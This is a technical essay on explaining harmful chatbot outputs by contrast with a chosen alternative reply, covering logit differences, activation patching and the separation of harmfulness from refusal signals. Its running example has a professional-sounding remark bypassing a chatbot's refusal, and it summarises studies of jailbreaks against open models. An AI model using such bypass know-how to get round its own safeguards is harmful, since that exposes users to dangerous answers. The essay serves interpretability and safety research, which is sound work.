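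An explainer can also choose the foil to match a mistake the reader is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. The contrastive explanation added that many people would choose resistance training, and explained only why pilates is better for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular answer with a model trained on other people's unaided choices.

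Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, were:

| Help with the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice, with no foil | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
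| Contrast with the predicted popular answer | 47% |

The predicted foil did significantly better than no foil. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and it did not differ significantly from using the participant's own answer as the foil. The study is therefore better evidence for including a sensible foil than for any particular way of choosing one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random foils did fairly well because most of the exercises were reasonable choices.

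The experiment also shows how a foil can mislead. The researchers made the AI's suggestion wrong in more than a quarter of cases, and in those cases the foil was even worse. People followed the bad suggestion 58 percent of the time, the same as when they saw no foil. Buçinca and colleagues think participants settled for the better of two bad options. A report that compares "eight" only with "twelve" could make a potentially fatal answer seem almost right.

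### What the rules required

The person asking may have expected something unreasonable. Suppose the woman wonders why the chatbot said eight painkillers a day rather than ten, because her friend takes ten. The question has an answer, but nobody should change the chatbot to say ten. A foil from the developer's published rules avoids this problem because the developer had already committed to that reply.

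Courts choose foils in a similar way. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that a court deciding whether a breach of duty caused damage imagines lawful conduct in place of the breach, and a better outcome for the plaintiff in place of the damage. Robertson (2009) describes the careful version of the test in a negligence case. The court identifies the injury and the allegedly negligent conduct, imagines correcting that conduct just enough to make it non-negligent while changing nothing else, and asks whether the correction would probably have prevented the injury.

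Broadbent treats the choice of foil as a question of law, and whether the breach made the difference between fact and foil as a question of fact. An incident team could divide its work the same way, with policy staff deciding what the rules required the chatbot to say and engineers finding out what would have made it say that.

Rules often allow more than one course of action, though. In one of Broadbent's imaginary cases, Jane is walking home drunk, in breach of a duty of care, when Richard swerves off the road, injuring her and damaging his car. Richard's lawyers would like the foil to be Jane staying off the streets, because that would make her the cause. Broadbent rejects this foil because Jane could have met her duty by drinking less and still been in the same place. A legally appropriate foil must involve only meeting the duty, not a particular way of meeting it that the law doesn't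 demand.

Broadbent applies this to *The Empire Jamaica*, a real case in which a ship crashed while its pilot was asleep. The pilot had no licence, so the owners had breached their duty by hiring him. But the court held that this breach did not cause the crash, since he was competent enough and a licence would not have kept him awake. In earlier work, Schaffer reached the same verdict by comparing what happened with a voyage under licensed officers. Broadbent objects that keeping the ship in port would also have been lawful and would have prevented the crash, and that Schaffer doesn't explain why this is the wrong foil. Broadbent's rule excludes it because the owners had no duty to keep the ship in port.

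Suppose the rules for the chatbot forbid dangerous doses, but allow it to refuse, to warn without giving a number, or to give the correct dose. A report that uses only refusal as the foil insists on one way of meeting the rule, as Richard's lawyers did. If any permitted reply can serve as the foil, both the nursing remark and the gap in the training text explain the harm, since changing either would have led to a permitted reply. The report can then show which change would lead to each permitted reply.

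A refusal is also an easy foil, because it would have prevented almost any harmful answer. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, discusses a similar choice in law. To hold a speeding driver liable, a court normally needs to find that the accident would not have happened at the legal speed. Shavell argues that this can be hard to show, which weakens the law's power to discourage negligence, and proposes asking instead whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. That test may suit someone deciding who should pay, but someone repairing the chatbot's answers also needs to know what would have happened if it had answered within the rules.

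Another weakness of using published rules as a source of foils is that the developer writes them. If the developer permits too much, a harmful answer may comply with the rules, which then provide no foil.

### Other systems and near misses

An investigator who doesn't trust the developer's rules can ask what a reasonable alternative system would have said. Buçinca and colleagues suggest taking the foil from established guidelines in fields that have them, such as medicine. They cite earlier research in which clinicians said they would prefer explanations of this kind. For the painkiller, a prescribing guideline would give "two" as the foil, whatever the developer's rules said.

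Another chatbot's answer can also be the foil, but two systems usually differ in many ways. When OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5, the models differed in architecture, training data and general ability as well as safety training. The researchers therefore also trained two models meant to differ only in safety training, which few investigators outside a developer could do.

The investigator can also take the foil from the model itself by asking why it didn't output the token with the second-highest logit. This foil doesn't depend on what anyone expected or what the rules required, and the difference to explain is often small. Miller notes that people are more likely to ask why a program labelled a bird a crow rather than a magpie than why it didn't label it an emu.

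Buçinca and colleagues object that a model's closest alternative may not match the way people reason about the task. A more basic objection for harmful outputs is that the runner-up may be no better than the original. The runner-up to "eight" might be "8", which is the same answer, or "ten", which is just as dangerous. A runner-up is a useful foil if it also begins a reply that somebody had reason to want. An investigator can check this with a recovery test, by replacing the original token with the runner-up and seeing whether the model continues acceptably.

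### When refusal is the wrong foil

Calling an output a failure implies that the model should have done something else. When the output is harmful, the obvious alternative is refusal, which is usually the right foil for a model trained to choose between complying and refusing, as o3 was. OpenAI's paper on safe completions shows why refusal may be the wrong foil for later models.

OpenAI first trains the newer models on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage of training, a reply earns the reward

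r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a full and dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a warning that sends the user to a pharmacist might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. (The scores are invented.) With these scores, training pushes the model towards the warning. An investigator who asks only why it didn't refuse is comparing the output with a reply that training discouraged.

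The right foil also depends on the prompt. If a user says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy calls for a courteous refusal, even if the information requested is general enough to give to other people. For that prompt, refusal is the right foil for the newer models too.

An investigator should also choose the foil using the rules that applied when the developer trained the model. The older o3 supplied the electrical values for setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but it refused when the researchers asked for the same values in words that suggested harmful intent. It is fair to ask why o3 complied rather than refused, and the reworded prompt provides a comparison case. Much of the reason o3 didn't give a partial answer with safety advice is that OpenAI had not yet adopted the method that taught models to do so. That is a criticism of OpenAI's choice of method, and examining o3's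 internal workings would add little to it.

Partial answers also make degrees of harm more important. OpenAI used a model to grade the unsafe replies that o3 and GPT-5 gave to 620 prompts related to biological risks. It rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. It can therefore be worth asking why a model gave one answer rather than a less harmful one, even when both break the rules.

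Developers may draw these lines differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses. An investigator studying a model that uses this method might need one foil for when it answers a request it should have refused and another for when it refuses without helping the user.

In the medicine case, the earlier causal model can't represent a warning without a number as a foil, because its only possible outputs are a refusal, the safe dose and a wrong dose. The investigator would have to add a variable for whether the developer trained the chatbot to give warnings about poorly documented combinations. A repair based on that cause could also protect people who ask about other such combinations.

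### What to record

A record for the medicine case might look like this:

- Fact: the chatbot wrote "up to eight a day". The limit with these sleeping tablets is two.
- Foil: "These two medicines can interact dangerously. I can't give you a safe number, so please ask a pharmacist before taking any."
- Kind of contrast: another property. The foil is imagined, and nobody has found a real conversation in which the chatbot gave this reply.
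- Whose question: the developer's medical policy team.
- Grounds: the rules in force on the day told the chatbot to warn users when it lacked reliable information about a combination.
- Foils set aside: a flat refusal, because the rules reserved it for people who showed an intent to harm themselves; "two", because the chatbot had no reliable source for it; "twelve", because it is also dangerous; last month's refusal, because the update changed several things at once and needs its own analysis.

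The record should include the foils that weren't chosen, because another reader may have a good reason to ask about one of them. The woman's doctor might still want to know why the chatbot didn't say "two", and could see from the record that the report doesn't answer that question.

The foil should be specific enough to test. Krarup and colleagues turn each user's foil into a constraint, such as a requirement to use a particular action, and run the planner again so the user can compare the two plans. With a chatbot, an investigator can write out the foil reply in full and measure how likely the model was to produce it. "A safer reply" is too vague, since two investigators could write quite different replies and get different results.

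## Measuring and testing the preference for the output over its foil

Once the fact and the foil are written down, an investigator with access to the model's logits can measure how much more likely the model was to produce the fact than the foil. For a single token, the standard measure is the logit difference, which gives the size of the model's preference but not its source. To find the source, researchers either divide the difference among the parts of the model that contributed to it, or replace one part and see whether the difference changes.

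### The logit difference

Write z(t) for the logit of a token t. The token's probability is e^z(t) divided by a total that is the same for every token, so the total cancels when we divide the fact's probability by the foil's:

p(fact) / p(foil) = e^z(fact) / e^z(foil) = e^(z(fact) − z(foil))

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

log [p(fact) / p(foil)] = z(fact) − z(foil)

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A difference of 0 means the tokens are equally likely. A difference of 1 makes the fact about 2.7 times as likely as the foil, and a difference of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

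Anything that raises the logits of the output and its foil by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". Some parts of the model may raise the logits of all names, because a name comes next. Those parts can't explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", and their effect cancels when we subtract one logit from the other.

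The difference can also be written in terms of the model's internal state. The last layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The model stores another list of the same length, an output vector w, for each token. To get a token's logit, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as h · w. So

z(fact) − z(foil) = h · (w(fact) − w(foil))

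For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), w(fact) = (3, 0) and w(foil) = (2, 1). The fact's logit is 6 and the foil's is 5. Subtracting the foil's output vector from the fact's gives (1, −1), and multiplying that by h gives 2 − 1 = 1, the same difference. A different foil gives a different list, so the same internal state can put the fact's logit far above one foil's and only slightly above another's.

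Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this form to study why models chose wrong tokens on standard benchmarks. They kept only cases with a logit difference above 1, because lower numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5, and a smaller preference might therefore come from rounding.

The state h is a running total to which each part of the model adds its output. These parts include attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers can therefore multiply each part's output by w(fact) − w(foil) to get its share of the logit difference, a method called direct logit attribution. The shares are not quite exact in most models, because a final step rescales the total before the model computes the logits. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026)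 applied the method to a model that predicts the rank of mathematical curves, and found that the attention heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits.

### One answer against three foils

An invented example shows how much the shares depend on the foil. Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to reply with a single word, so that a refusal and every possible dose compete at the same step. She also quotes the daily limit on the painkiller's packet. Four parts of the model contribute to the logits:

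| Contribution | "eight" (H) | "Sorry" (R) | "two" (C) | "twelve" (H2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic recall | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm detection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompt detail | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total logit | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |

Topic recall responds to a question about doses and raises the score of every number. Harm detection raises the refusal's score only weakly. The false fact, that the usual doses are safe with these sleeping tablets, raises the scores of both dangerous numbers. The prompt detail, the limit she quoted, raises the score of "eight" and, to a lesser extent, "two".

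Subtracting each foil's column from the column for "eight" gives:

| Contribution | Rather than "Sorry" | Rather than "two" | Rather than "twelve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic recall | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm detection | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt detail | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logit difference | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Odds for "eight" | about 148 to 1 | about 12 to 1 | about 2.7 to 1 |

Topic recall contributes most to the preference for "eight" when the foil is a refusal. The false fact contributes most when the foil is the safe dose, and the prompt detail contributes most when the foil is the other dangerous dose. An investigator who looked only at the logit of "eight" would attribute half of it to topic recall, even though topic recall did not favour "eight" over either of the other numbers.

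Logit differences also add up across foils:

(H − R) = (H − C) + (C − R)

The preference for "eight" over a refusal is 5, of which 2.5 is a preference for the wrong dose over the right one and 2.5 is a preference for the right dose over a refusal. The false fact contributes 2 to H − R but nothing to C − R. Someone who wants to know why the chatbot gave any dose at all may learn more from C − R, which leaves out the reasons for choosing the wrong dose.

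Removing the largest contributor to a difference does not always reverse it. Removing the false fact lowers the logit for "eight" from 6 to 4, which is still above the 3.5 for "two". The model would still be more likely to say "eight", at odds of about 1.6 to 1, because of the limit she quoted. To make "two" the more likely answer, the developer would have to supply the right fact as well as remove the false one. Removing topic recall would also leave "eight" ahead of "Sorry", with logits of 3 and 1.

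The logit difference doesn't measure how often the model produces either token. It would still be about 2.5 if "eight" had one chance in a million and "two" had one in 12 million. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, therefore also reports the difference in probability. This always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts. It is also useful when similar tokens take up much of the probability, as "8" might here.

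Probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they can change little when a model's preferences change a lot. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The phrase in the earlier example raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100. That is less than a percentage point, but the log odds rose by about 4.6, nearly as much as the whole preference for "eight" over "Sorry".

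*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured models' moral judgments by comparing words such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In 59 percent of the examples, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1, so changes in its judgment barely affected the probability but were still visible on the logarithmic scale.

### Foils that cover several tokens

A foil may be a set of alternative tokens. The woman's doctor might ask why the chatbot didn't give one of the safe doses, and a safety team might count "Sorry", "sorry" and "cannot" as the same refusal. Researchers combine the logits of the tokens in such a set in two main ways.

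One way to handle several foils is to average them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) used multiple-choice questions with four options and measured how far the logit of the correct option moved relative to the average of all four. (Including the correct option in the average shrinks the result to three-quarters of what it would be against the average of the other three.) *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence level a model expressed with the average of the nine other levels it could have chosen.

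The other way is to add up the probabilities of the whole set. In terms of logits, this means raising e to the power of each one, adding the results and taking the logarithm, an operation called *log-sum-exp*:

log [p(fact) / p(any foil in the set)] = z(fact) − log(e^z1 + e^z2 + …)

The two methods can give very different results. In the invented example, with "Sorry", "two" and "twelve" as the foils, log-sum-exp gives a difference of 0.78, which means the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that the model says "eight" rather than any of the three. The average of the foils' logits is 3.17, which gives a difference of 2.83. That would convert to odds of 17 to 1, but these are not the odds of anything the model might do. Adding an irrelevant word with a logit of −7 to the set raises the averaged difference to about 5.4 but barely changes the log-sum-exp figure.

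*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this kind of dilution. It compared words for living things with words for lifeless ones, using the average over each full set, the average over only the highest-scoring words, and a difference in average probability. The researchers kept the full average because it was stable across models and covered the complete contrast. An average can also be divided exactly among the parts of a model, which log-sum-exp can't be because each foil's weight depends on how likely it is.

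Neither method corrects for a badly chosen set of foils. Averaging the three foils makes the false fact the largest contributor, at 1.33, even though it did nothing to favour "eight" over "twelve". With log-sum-exp, "twelve" makes up about 80 percent of the foils' combined probability, so the comparison is mostly with another dangerous answer. These results illustrate Northcott's worry about mixed sets of alternatives numerically.

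Putting only one kind of alternative in each set is safer. For questions where any number above a given one is correct, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable numbers and subtracts the total for the unacceptable ones. An investigator of the medicine case could compare all the dangerous doses with all the safe ones. In the invented example, the dangerous doses are "eight" and "twelve", the safe dose is "two", and the odds of a dangerous dose are about 17 to 1.

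Researchers measure refusal with the same arithmetic. A *compliance-refusal margin* is the logit difference between a set of complying words and a set of refusing words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computes it from the ten highest logits in each set. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) applies log-sum-exp to the logits of eight refusing words, including "sorry" and "unable", and eight complying words, including "sure" and "step". To check that a part of the model affected refusal in particular, and not just any words, the researchers also measured its effect on 16 pairs of random word lists of the same size. If the ratio of its effect on the real lists to its effect on the random ones were near one, the part would have no special connection with refusal.

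### Foils that are whole replies

Most foils are longer than one token. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

log p(reply) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + …

To compute this, the investigator feeds the model the written reply and records the probability the model gives each token, whether or not it would have chosen that token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) scored numbers that models read from bar charts this way, because a number can take several tokens and the first may be the same in both answers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used the same subtraction for full responses, taking the log-probability of a response people preferred minus that of one they didn't.

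If two replies begin with the same words, those words cancel out of the difference in log probability between the replies. "You can take up to eight a day" and "You can take up to two a day" are identical until the number, but each token after the number depends on a different preceding text. Suppose the chatbot favours "eight" over "two" by a logit difference of 1. It continues with "a day" 90 percent of the time after "eight" but only 45 percent of the time after "two", when it often writes "tablets a day" instead. The difference in log probability between the full replies is then about 1.7, and the extra 0.7 comes from a choice of wording that has nothing to do with safety.

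This is one reason to focus on the token where the replies diverge. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the model left a correct path. Four language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that passed a recovery test. Depending on the benchmark, only 17 to 41 percent of failures yielded a suitable pair. Tan and colleagues leave to future work the errors that build up over several steps, and suggest comparing phrases or reasoning steps instead of tokens.

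A refusal can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording can be misleadingly low. The foil in the earlier record, a warning that the two medicines interact, is more than 20 words long. The model might often give such a warning but almost never in exactly those words.

Researchers deal with this by adding up the probabilities of several wordings or by scoring a typical opening. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't", combining two versions that differ only in the type of apostrophe. That opening began about 88 percent of the refusals in a set of 11,000 replies. The score was still an imperfect guide, as it was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one in about 76 percent of comparisons.

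*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) added up the probabilities of a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani". The total favours short phrases. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token refusal has a probability of about 0.5 and a 40-token refusal about 0.0001. The paper therefore also took the best-scoring phrase and divided its log-probability by its length. That makes languages easier to compare, but the result no longer gives the odds of a refusal. Adding up probabilities would also count some replies twice if the list contained both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but".

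A slower method is to ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and count the refusals, the warnings and the replies that give a dose. The counts include wordings that nobody thought to list, and outsiders who can't see the logits can use the method too. It works poorly for rare replies, since a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 would probably not appear.

### Activation patching

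Dividing up a logit difference can miss a cause of the output. The nursing remark switched off the chatbot's refusal, though it isn't in the invented table. The table shows that harm detection contributed only 1 to "Sorry", but not that it would have contributed more without the remark. To see that, we need a second prompt that leaves the remark out.

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. For the medicine case, it could go like this:

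1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the woman's question with and without the nursing remark.
2. Run the model on the question without the remark, and save its internal states. This is the *source* run.
3. Run the model on the question with the remark, and record the logit difference between "eight" and "Sorry". This is the *destination* run.
4. Repeat the destination run, but overwrite one internal state with the saved one and let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
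5. Record the new logit difference, then do the same for other states.

Researchers usually report the result as the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closed:

score = (LD patched − LD destination) / (LD source − LD destination)

LD stands for the logit difference. A score of 0 means the patch left the preference unchanged, and 1 means it moved the preference to that of the source run. Suppose that without the nursing remark, harm detection adds 8 to "Sorry" instead of 1, and everything else stays the same. The logit difference is then 6 − 8 = −2, and the chatbot will probably refuse. Patching harm detection into the original run changes the difference from 5 to −2, for a score of 1. Patching topic recall scores 0, because the topic is the same in both prompts.

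Topic recall contributed most to the preference for "eight" over "Sorry", but patching attributes no effect to it. Both results are correct. The table compares two outputs for one prompt. Patching also compares two prompts, so it identifies what changed the preference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a model that completes sentences about who leads which country. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can reveal the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that detect a question about political leaders.

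The second prompt therefore has to suit the foil. If the foil is "two", removing the nursing remark doesn't help, because the difference between "eight" and "two" is 2.5 with or without it. The denominator is then zero and the score is undefined. A better second prompt might ask about a pair of medicines for which the model has learned that the limit is two. If the part that supplied the false fact adds 3 to "two" and nothing to "eight" on that prompt, the difference is −2.5, and patching that part into the original run gives a score of 1.

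Real prompts can come close to this problem, and the small gap between the runs then produces huge or erratic scores. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards prompt pairs with a small gap, leaving 229 of 256 in one test. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of what makes a model start a citation, keeps only pairs whose two runs clearly favour opposite tokens. Such filters make the scores more stable but remove borderline cases, which may work differently.

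Patching can also reveal parts of a model that affect the output only through later parts. Poonia and Jain told small models to answer as personas that differed by one token, such as an "Asian student" and a "good student". For each pair, they took the questions that the model answered correctly as the first persona and wrongly as the second, and copied states from the correct run into the wrong one. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching early MLP layers and middle attention layers had the largest effects. But the only MLP layers that affected the logits directly were near the end, so direct logit attribution would have missed the early ones, where the model seems to have processed the persona. A chatbot might process a remark about nursing in a similar way.

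The direction of copying matters too. In the medicine case, the harm required both a way past the refusal and a false fact. Suppose the second prompt has neither, because it omits the nursing remark and asks about a well-documented pair of medicines. Copying either state from that harmless run into the harmful one prevents the harm, but copying either state the other way doesn't cause it, because the other condition is still missing. Copying into the harmful run is therefore the better way to look for possible repairs.

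When either of two parts would be enough by itself, replacing one can have little effect because the other compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of a disabled component's contribution. Testing a part this way can therefore make it look less than a third as important as it is.

For outputs of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses the difference between whole answers in the same formula. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes patching that measures the effect on one token at a time from patching that measures the effect on the entire sequence. Token-by-token patching shows at which step a part of the model matters, while whole-sequence patching also captures how the tokens depend on one another. For the chatbot's one-paragraph answer, token-by-token patching would help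 separate what made it start answering from what made it write "eight".

### Misleading patching scores

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change in either logit can change the logit difference. A patch that reverses the preference for "eight" over "Sorry" may have raised the logit of "Sorry" or lowered that of "eight", and these can lead to different replies. In the invented example, suppose a patch lowers the logit of "eight" from 6 to −1 and changes nothing else. The difference becomes −2 and the patch gets a perfect score of 1. But "Sorry" still has a logit of only 1, while "twelve" has 5, so the chatbot will most likely tell the woman to take twelve.

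Patches that only damage the model can also score well. If a patch made every token equally likely, the chatbot would produce random words, but the difference between "eight" and "Sorry" would fall from 5 to 0 and the score would be 0.71. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers as well as the difference between them. *reward-lens* (2026) notes that patching can put a model into states unlike those it normally enters, so the risk depends partly on how realistic the patched states are.

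*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, counted a patch as switching the model's answer between A and B only if those two answers together still had a probability of at least 0.30. Both of the bad patches just described would fail this test. After the patch that lowers "eight", for example, "eight" and "Sorry" together have a probability of about 2 percent. This safeguard doesn't apply to the usual graded score, which the paper also reported and which can still rise when a patch does damage.

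A control prompt helps catch a patch that pushes the model towards one answer whatever the question. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copied a state from a prompt that spelled out a constraint into two others, one where the constraint applied and one with the constraint removed. A patch succeeded only if it moved the log odds between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 in the first and by no more than 1 in the second. The researchers set these limits before seeing the results. In the medicine case, a patch that restores refusals should make the chatbot decline the woman's question but not a nurse's question about a harmless pair of medicines.

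### Whether the choice of measure matters

The best-known evidence that the measure can change a diagnosis comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalled facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Earlier research had suggested that the model retrieved such facts while processing the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at every position, and compared the total effect at the last token of the name with the total effect at its middle tokens. They did this with both probability and logit difference, and with two ways of making the second prompt:

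| Second prompt | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A similar subject, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| The same subject with random noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a similar subject, both measures ranked the last token highest, but its lead looked far larger with probability. With random noise, probability still ranked the last token highest, while logit difference favoured the middle ones. An investigator could therefore have located the fact in a different place by changing only the measure.

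Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss parts of a model that work against the correct answer. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, two attention heads in a smaller GPT-2 model lower the score of the right name. That name already had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered prompts. Since a probability can't go below zero, patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, which was barely enough to stand out from the other heads, and one of the two went undetected. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to about 0.0005 and neither head was detected, though logit difference still detected both.

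These experiments used models that are now very old, so the size of the disagreement in GPT-2 XL is weak evidence of how much the measure would matter in a current model. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice also draws on work with the GPT-2 family, but some of it has become routine. *How Do LLMs Cite?* and *Test, then Route* both use the normalised logit difference, and the second adds the check for damage.

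In a more recent study, *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary versions of models with versions trained to follow instructions. They copied the trained weights of one component at a time into the ordinary version, rather than copying internal states. They then measured how far the ordinary version's internal state moved towards a direction associated with following the instruction, or how close its next-token predictions came to those of the trained version. The two measures gave similar results about which components mattered, including in Llama-3.1-8B, which is several times the size of GPT-2 XL.

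This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because neither measure was a logit difference or the probability of a single answer. Neither measure used a foil either, so their agreement suggests that a finding can hold with a different measure, but not that it would hold with a different foil, which changes the question.

The kind of intervention affected the results more than the choice of measure did. Copying weights mainly identified neurons in the early layers, while copying internal states identified attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues think that the early neurons hold what the model learned in training and that the middle layers pass it on. If so, a developer deciding what to retrain and an engineer looking for a place to monitor the chatbot could need different answers, even with the same fact and foil.

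## When the foil is a refusal

"Why did the model not refuse?" has two different answers. The model may not have registered the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. "Registered" means only that the model's internal state resembled the states that other harmful requests produce, and doesn't imply awareness.

The causal model of the medicine case doesn't distinguish between these two answers. It uses one variable, D, for whether the nursing remark hid the danger from the chatbot's safety training. The remark may have made the question look routine, so that nothing inside the chatbot marked it as risky. Or the chatbot may have marked the question as risky, but the remark stopped this from leading to a refusal. D is 1 and the transcript is the same in both cases.

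The two cases need different repairs, though. If the model failed to detect the risk, the developer needs training examples of risky dosing questions in professional language. If the model detected the risk, those examples may help little, and the developer has to strengthen the link between detecting a risk and declining.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single *direction*, a list of numbers as long as the model's internal state. Adding this list to the state, which researchers call steering, made the models refuse even harmless requests. Researchers often assumed that the same direction also represented harmfulness.

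Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because the software adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn.

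They then sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks, into four kinds: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted, and harmless ones that it refused. The first two kinds are what a developer wants, and their states formed two clusters. The researchers checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell closer to:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
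|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the last token of the instruction, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the instruction was the only one where the states grouped by harmfulness for both kinds of mistake in all the models.

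The researchers acknowledge that the clusters are inconclusive. The later position might also represent harmfulness, but incorrectly, and that error might cause the wrong reply. To rule this out, they needed to change each signal and see what happened.

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. It was nearly unrelated to the refusal direction. For Llama 2, they report a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are at right angles. Yet steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions.

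The researchers therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request they added a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. The typical results were:

| Request | Steering | Answer |
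|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | "No" |
| Harmful | Towards refusal | "No" |

When the model was given a request for a cake recipe, steering it towards harmfulness changed its answer about whether the request was dangerous, but steering it towards refusal didn't. The last row shows that refusal steering did have an effect, since it made the model answer "No" about a request it would otherwise have called harmful. The simplest explanation is that the refusal direction makes refusing words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

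In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words of refusal, and said it would be worth asking whether models represent declining at all. A weak refusal signal may therefore mean only that the model was unlikely to produce the usual refusal words.

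These results make the second diagnosis a real possibility. For some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that uses only a model's own harmfulness signal. On one type of jailbreak that had worked against Qwen2, it flagged 75 percent of the prompts as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, flagged 17.8 percent. So in most of those failures, the model complied even though it had internally represented the prompt as harmful.

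The harmful requests in these experiments asked for something nobody should provide, whereas in the medicine case the woman's question was innocent and only the answer was dangerous. A low harmfulness signal at the end of her question might therefore be correct. An investigator would learn more by looking at what happened while the chatbot was writing "eight".

### Harm that registers during the answer

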